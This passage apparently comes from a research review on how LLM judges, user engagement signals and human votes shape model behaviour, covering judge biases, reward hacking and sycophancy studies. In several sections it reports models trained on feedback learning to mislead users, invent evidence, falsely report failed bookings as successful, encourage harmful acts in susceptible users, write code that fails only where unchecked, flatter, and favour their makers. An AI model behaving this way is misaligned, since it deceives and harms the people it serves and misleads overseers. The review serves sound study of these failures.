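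To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90 per cent of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. This is impressive because models 10 points apart beat each other almost equally often.

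The correlation is evidence that AutoEval can predict how Arena's visitors will vote on models that were not in its training data, but not that those visitors choose the better answers. If voters overlooked factual errors, a reward model trained on their votes will tend not to penalize such errors, which will make its predictions of votes more accurate.

Arena's test also used models whose makers could not yet have selected them with AutoEval. Arena now suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool. A company could therefore screen far more variants than the 27 Meta tried, and some would score well only because the reward model misjudged them. Later votes from visitors should expose those variants.

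### The order of the answers

The order in which a judge reads two answers can decide the result. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most early judges favoured whichever answer came first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng swapped the order of two summaries. GPT-4 reversed its verdict 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and Llama 2 89 per cent.

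Disagreement rates above 50 per cent cannot come from indecision alone. If a judge picks answer A with probability p regardless of its position, and makes each decision independently, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1−p), which never exceeds 50 per cent. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues measured a rate of 55.4 per cent across judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and 78.8 per cent for Gemma. These models date from 2024, so the figures may overstate the problem for current judges.

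The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and discard those with contradictory verdicts. In a small experiment, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) judged 382 pairs twice and used the 307 with consistent verdicts directly for DPO. With judges as unstable as Awuni and colleagues', the same rule would discard more than half of the data, including pairs in which one answer really was better. Swapping can also make judges less accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

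### Longer answers

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that adding a single instruction could greatly change the results. The baseline model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

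Their correction resembles the style control that Arena introduced a few months later. They fit

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ_x)

where θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and φ and ψ are weights fitted for each model. Setting Δ to zero then gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

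| Model | Concise, before | Detailed, before | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo but left a difference of about 12 points for the other two. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but only 38 models were in common, so the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

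This corrects a leaderboard but does nothing to the preference pairs used in training. Tülu 3 addresses the problem there by changing the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all of an answer's tokens, so long answers can affect the total more than short ones. Ai2 divides by length, writing |y| for an answer's number of tokens:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_chosen|) · log(π(y_chosen|x)/π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − (β/|y_rejected|) · log(π(y_rejected|x)/π_ref(y_rejected|x)) )

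In a trial on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO raised the average test score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 55.2. But Ai2 tried six settings of the new version, one of which scored 46.8, and only one setting of ordinary DPO, which gave the new version an advantage in the comparison.

Judges also differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* found that three of five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. A length correction fitted to one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

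### A judge's own answers

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to prefer their own news summaries to those written by people or other models. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for them rose or fell in proportion. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers say the correlation cannot prove it.

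A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified. When these models were wrong, however, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues questioned even that remaining bias in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). A model that fails a maths problem is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. They therefore measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a third model's answer, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. With this control, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. When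 they repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

AI judges sometimes strongly favour their own answers even when those answers are wrong. On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it favoured its own answers 19 percentage points more than other wrong answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judge models favour answers from their own model family. Qwen models wrote the best answers in the test, so an accurate Qwen judge could look biased by often voting for them. The researchers therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen answers received 62 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54 per cent from the others. In all four families, support was higher from the family's own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Familiarity may explain much of this difference.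 Judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name should not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports this result for answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8 per cent. Shared mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a model that has learned something false will rate an answer that repeats it as correct. Either way, preference data labelled by a model will favour that model's answers.

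### How one model's habits reach another

Training can turn a slight bias in the judge into a strong bias in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the first resembles the judge's own writing and so wins 56.7 per cent of the time, the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer's reward is 0.27 higher. If the model starts by giving each answer half of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β gives the first answer 63 per cent of the time when β = 0.5, and 94 per cent when β = 0.1.

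In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote some of the answers and scored all of them. If it favoured its own phrasing or layout, models trained on the data would learn to write more like GPT-4. A judge from the same family may then rate those models too highly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias in judges when the student model had learned from data written by the judge itself, a model related to it through training, or another model from the same family. This bias is harder to detect than the other known biases because the judge is not scoring its own text.

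A model's description of itself could spread by the same route, although these experiments did not test for it. Suppose an answer in the pool begins "As an AI developed by OpenAI" and wins because the rest of it is good. DPO then makes the student more likely to produce the whole answer, including the opening. The same applies to an answer that praises its own accuracy. Company names are fairly easy to filter out, but a boastful tone is much harder.

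### When an AI judge is good enough

The strongest argument for LLM judges is that they are cheap and fast. In the experiment that kept 307 consistent pairs, training a small model on the first 89 took four and a half minutes and made its writing noticeably less repetitive. Ai2 chose GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 largely because of its low price and speed. Ai2 had compared five judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the models trained on their judgments had average test scores between 56.6 and 57.3. But most of those tests measure skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge, so the scores would barely change if a model copied another model's tone or made a false claim about who made it.

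AI judges agree moderately well with people, but people also disagree with one another. In UltraFeedback's check on 400 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time, while pairs of students agreed 55 to 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority 68.6 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would give 33 per cent agreement.

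A newer test by Awuni and colleagues is less encouraging. Even on 266 comparisons where two human experts agreed, their panel of AI judges matched the experts only 57.1 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1 per cent of the time. Changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5 per cent of the results. Such judges are adequate for telling a good answer from a poor one, but the results of close contests depend too much on which models are judging. Asking the judge to reason before deciding gives mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes had the opposite effect, particularly in Qwen models.

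One clear advantage of LLM judges over Arena's visitors is that the judges work from written instructions. A developer can tell them to value accuracy over charm, and researchers have tried rubrics that favour prosocial answers. However, rewriting the rubric is less likely to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In the medical experiment, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the researchers removed the rubric.

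## Models trained for engagement, sales and votes

A developer can reward a model for how its audience reacts, such as by talking for longer, buying a product or giving a vote, without writing criteria for a good response. OpenAI partly did this when it used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o, but it combined that reward with others and published few details. Researchers have run more controlled tests, in which the audience's reaction is the whole reward or has a known weight, and have compared the resulting model with the same model trained without that reward.

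### Chai: picking the reply that keeps people talking

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these conversations longer and bring more users back. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They then kept its parameters fixed. At each turn, GPT-J drafted four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method changes behaviour only mildly compared with reinforcement learning, because picking from four drafts can make a given reply at most four times as likely as before.

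Irvine and colleagues labelled up to 24 million training examples from users' behaviour instead of asking people to judge the replies. One kind of label counted a reply as good if the user carried on talking, another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply, and a third only if both were true. The team trained a reward model on each kind of label and tested each model on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

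| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, and the one that barely lengthened them had twice that effect. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points. Keeping people in a conversation is apparently different from giving them a reason to come back, so "engagement" is too vague a term for a training target.

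More data made conversations longer still, by about 50 per cent. No single test reached the "up to 70%" given in the paper's summary, although the gain from more data and a further 14 per cent from drafting 16 replies would compound to about that figure. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

A reward model with only 124 million parameters produced these large effects on real users. But Irvine and colleagues measured only use and ratings. They did not check whether the winning replies were more flattering or less true, or whether the people who stayed benefited from staying.

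### Meta: training for hearts

A later study at Meta did track some of the drawbacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to an answer. They tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards: helpfulness at a weight of 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent.

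Both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and the loss of helpfulness was greater at the higher weight. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes both as maintained. Refusals caused part of the conflict, because people rarely give a heart to an answer that turns them down. The reward model therefore gave lower scores to refusals, even when refusing was right.

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When optimised too hard, the model also began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye was an easy way for the model to get hearts.

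They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. But only about 0.1 per cent of answers get a heart, and a 28 per cent increase raises that to 0.128 per cent. Even if hearts caused people to stay, such a small change would hardly affect retention. The correlation probably arises because people who already enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and come back.

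### *Moloch's Bargain*: simulated customers, voters and readers

Few researchers have a product with millions of users, so most use a language model to simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this for three kinds of competition. Their models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

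For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who each gave their thoughts and chose one of the messages. These shoppers and voters came from a collection of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these reactions. *Rejection fine-tuning* is instruction tuning on only the message that most of the audience chose. *Text feedback* adds a second task, predicting what each of the 20 people thought of the two messages. The idea is that a comment such as "I like the colours but the price puts me off" contains more information than a vote.

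They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 1,024 sources per task and tested them on another 1,024. In the table, a gain is the tuned model's win rate against the untuned version, as judged by the simulated audience, minus 50 percentage points. The last three columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o detected a problem.

| Problem | Model | Gain, rejection | Gain, text feedback | Before tuning | After rejection | After text feedback |
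|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
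| | Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten rows. One tuned model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description. Another tuned model's post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. "Disinformation" here means any figure not in the source, so the label covers small slips as well as serious lies.

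The trade-off looks worse in the abstract than in the table. The abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise came from Llama with text feedback. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

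Dishonesty probably does not explain the sales gain either. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if all of those extra pitches had won, instead of half, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. The number of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by half or more (from about 9 to 15 with rejection fine-tuning), while its sales hardly changed. Misleading claims seem to have come with a more promotional style. El and Zou had no control model tuned on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the increase comes from tuning of any sort.

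Text feedback was slightly better at winning. Its average gain was about the same as that of rejection fine-tuning in sales, 0.7 points higher in elections and 0.8 points higher on social media. But when El and Zou tuned GPT-4o-mini itself for the same audience, rejection fine-tuning did better in sales and on social media. They could not test elections because OpenAI's service blocked tuning on election material. Across the ten rows of the table, problems rose by an average of 29 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and 34 per cent with text feedback. Without Qwen's social-media disinformation, the averages are 16 and 17 per cent, so there is little evidence that one method is more harmful than the other.

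### A different answer for the susceptible

El and Zou's models wrote one message for everybody. A chatbot often knows something about the person it is talking to, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what follows from that. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

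- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, and the booking software failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
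- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The starting model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well, except in some of the conversations about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter model.

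Williams and colleagues had built these simulated users to reward bad answers, so the result is not surprising. They therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which most users gave good ratings to sound advice and only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement. The model could read a short description of each user's character, which suggested either independence or a tendency to rely on the chatbot. It learned to encourage the 2 per cent and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Other descriptions also worked, so the model did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible.

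The formula for the best choice under a KL penalty shows why such a small group is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. In the Great Wall example, with β = 0.5 and a starting split of 60 to 40, the model gives independent users the correct answer 92 per cent of the time if they put it one point ahead. If dependent users put the flattering answer one point ahead, they get the correct one only 17 per cent of the time. The size of the group affects how quickly the model learns, but not these percentages. A model that could not tell the users apart would learn from the average, a lead of 0.96 points for the correct answer, and would give that answer to everyone 91 per cent of the time. Paid labellers therefore offer some protection, since the model usually knows nothing about the labeller who will judge its answer.

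Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly moved, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they were the same as before training. Adding conventional safety data improved the scores but changed the behaviour little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

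The study's weak point is that it did not test real users. Williams and colleagues concede this, and also that one of their settings is unrealistic. Their case depends on the modest assumption that a small share of real users would reward a harmful answer and could be identified from what they write.

### How well simulated audiences stand in for people

In one direct check, El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch made them more likely to buy. One pitch in each pair came from the untuned Llama model and the other from the version tuned with text feedback. They chose the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated shoppers. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

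The test supports the claim that a model that sells better in simulation also sells better to real people. It provides little evidence about the harm, because at a rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 tuned pitches would have misrepresented the product. People were mostly choosing between honest texts.

Changing the simulated audience changed the harms more than the gains. El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas defined only by age, sex, location, education and income. The tuned models won by at least as much as before in most comparisons. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 per cent on average, and populist language by 19 per cent. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 per cent. The original figures for those two problems therefore depended on the simulated audience.

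Comparisons from 2026 give further reason for caution, though they concern simulated users who work through tasks with an assistant, not shoppers or voters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed frustration, and gave more positive feedback on everything. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made assistants look worse on the hardest tasks than participants in the United States did, and better on moderately difficult ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) studied where people first click on a web page and found that models tended to predict what the designer had intended and missed mistakes that many people made.

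If simulated audiences are more forgiving than real ones, a model can probably get away with more in simulations, which would exaggerate the harm. El and Zou similarly note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish an invented claim. This applies to a voter who follows the news, but less to a shopper who has only the sales pitch to go on.

Nobody appears to have repeated *Moloch's Bargain* with real customers or voters. The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), also used simulation and found a much larger effect. Its models, including the same Qwen3 8B, played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The reward was the change in that probability,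 plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to count.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor could move a sceptical juror by 86 percentage points, up from 37. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also invented claims in tasks it had not been trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. By the end of training, 73 per cent of the smaller prosecutor's trials against a neutral juror contained false information, as did nearly all of its trials against a sceptical one.

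Across these 8,800 trials, after allowing for the strength of each case, misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a conviction. So were some honest tactics, including appeals to logic, and the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest. Some of the false claims may have been mistakes, because training made the models worse at recognising their own false claims when asked about them directly.

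The juror model also counted the misleading tactics, so any it failed to recognise could affect both the reward and the measurement. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading tactics. Their effect was larger than El and Zou's, probably because they trained more intensively; El and Zou made only one pass over the winning messages. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports similar deception by bargaining agents, also in simulation.

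### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. After the Llama model was trained against it with reinforcement learning, the share of answers approved by people who had three minutes to check each one rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 47 to 70 per cent.

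A reward model trained on judgements of this task gave a similar result, with approval rising by 6 points. In programming, where the models were rewarded when their programs passed the two simplest tests, approval rose by 14.3 points. The tuned models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that failed only in places people seldom checked.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they would have caught more errors with more time. But they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, an incentive that Arena's visitors don't have.

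### *DarkBench*: friendship, flattery and favouring the maker

None of these experiments measured whether training for an audience makes a model praise itself or its maker. El and Zou came closest, but their models learned to promote other companies' products. The main evidence on self-promotion comes from finished chatbots.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour. Three language models judged the answers. Three of the six categories of manipulative behaviour correspond roughly to engaging, sycophantic and self-promoting answers. "User retention" means trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. "Sycophancy" covers even slight dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing views. "Brand bias" means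 making the chatbot's own company, model or products look better than competitors, as when a Meta model put Llama first in a ranking of chatbots.

| Model | User retention | Sycophancy | Brand bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 9% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 16% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 7% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 3% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 23% | 8% |
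| Mistral 7B | 93% | 32% | 1% |
| Average of all 14 | 77% | 13% | 29% |

A model can show one of the three behaviours often and another rarely. Mistral 7B was the most sycophantic model in the test but almost never favoured its maker, while GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Removing a model's sycophancy may therefore not stop it from favouring its maker.

The prompts invite the behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. "User retention" describes the content of an answer and doesn't measure whether anybody came back, so a high score is not evidence of an effect like Chai's. The judges were also biased. For example, Gemini found less brand bias in Google's models than the other two judges did. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current ones.

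*DarkBench* cannot show which training signal caused these behaviours. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but testing finished models provides no evidence about design. The same answer could come from preference tuning on users' reactions, a handful of examples about the company in the instruction data, or web text. Separating these causes would require testing checkpoints from each training stage or training two models that differ in one signal.

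The bias could plausibly come from web text. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that three commercial models always recommended well-known brands when the products looked identical, but stopped doing so once there was any sign of a difference in quality. It did not test the makers' own products. But if models favour well-known AI companies in the same way, a famous company's models would score high for brand bias and an obscure company's models low, even if neither had learned to favour its maker. Asking every model about every maker's products would help test this. If Gemini and Claude recommend OpenAI's products as readily as GPT-4 does, that would suggest GPT-4's answers reflect OpenAI's fame more than a learned preference for its maker.

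## Do human votes reward flattery?

Human votes are more direct evidence of where flattery comes from than the behaviour of finished chatbots, because researchers can compare the answers people chose with those they rejected. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong, training on these votes could make models sycophantic.

### Matching the user's beliefs

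The usual view that human preferences cause sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five deferred to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

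The companies had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a cause in that company's HH-RLHF dataset. The name stands for "helpful and harmless", and in the helpfulness part crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of these choices and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

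P(A beats B) = σ(Σ_i α_i · φ_i)

where φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between two scores built up from named features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that Sharma and colleagues had held back, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

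No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. In the Great Wall pair, the flattering answer matches the user's belief and the correct answer is more truthful. If both features had a weight of 0.24, they would cancel out and the vote would split evenly.

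Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimized answers more strongly against it, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a second version by adding a dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. When they used each version to pick the best of many answers, the original produced less truthful results. In another test, people and reward models chose between a correction and a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake. Both tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

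These results support the paper's conclusion that human preferences are "likely" part of the cause, but they do not show how large a part. The regression also has trouble separating agreement from correctness, because a response that agrees with a user who is right is also correct. The truthfulness feature should account for some of this overlap, but only as well as GPT-4 could tell what was true.

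### Comfort and hedging in preferred answers

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check against. For these, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines *social sycophancy* as protecting the user's self-image too much. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, or accepting a doubtful framing of the problem. Some of the same researchers found that validation made people less willing to apologise.

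GPT-4o labelled answers that judges had preferred or rejected, for 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

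The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the third are not. But the advice set includes UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 made the choices, so the left half of the table mixes human and GPT-4 preferences. Hedging can also be the right response to an uncertain question.

The gaps look far too small to explain how the finished models behave. On a separate set of advice questions, 11 models validated the user in 72 per cent of their answers on average, compared with 22 per cent for people who answered the same questions. The models also received both sides of 1,591 quarrels, one of which GPT-4o had rewritten from the wrongdoer's point of view. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told each party that it was not in the wrong.

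### Was the agreement warranted?

On 14 October 2026, researchers at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the usual account. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. One of their examples of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall is visible from space.

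The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in all. The first two datasets were HH-RLHF, whose crowd workers were asked to choose answers as if they had written the requests, and Chatbot Arena. The third, Community Alignment, was designed to study people with diverse values, and its annotators, who came from five countries, chose among four answers. The researchers split each of these choices into three pairs.

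A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
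| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. Their breakdown by type of claim supports this conclusion less clearly than the overall margins do.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
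|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF fits their conclusion fairly well, since the margin falls from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, however, the largest margin in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most to confirm a mistake. Chance is unlikely to explain a margin that large, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins only for categories with more than 100 comparisons, and even with 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points.

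Votes also varied with the user's attitude to criticism. In Arena, when the user's claim was valid, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points if the user seemed closed to criticism and by 13.4 if the user invited it. When the claim was invalid and the user invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Voters were judging answers to their own questions, so some of those who asked for correction apparently did want it.

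Community Alignment's overall margin is small, but the margins in some subsets are larger. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. The first figure is imprecise because it comes from only 375 pairs, or 125 choices, but it is still a reason not to assume that the dataset is free of any preference for agreement.

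### What the ties conceal

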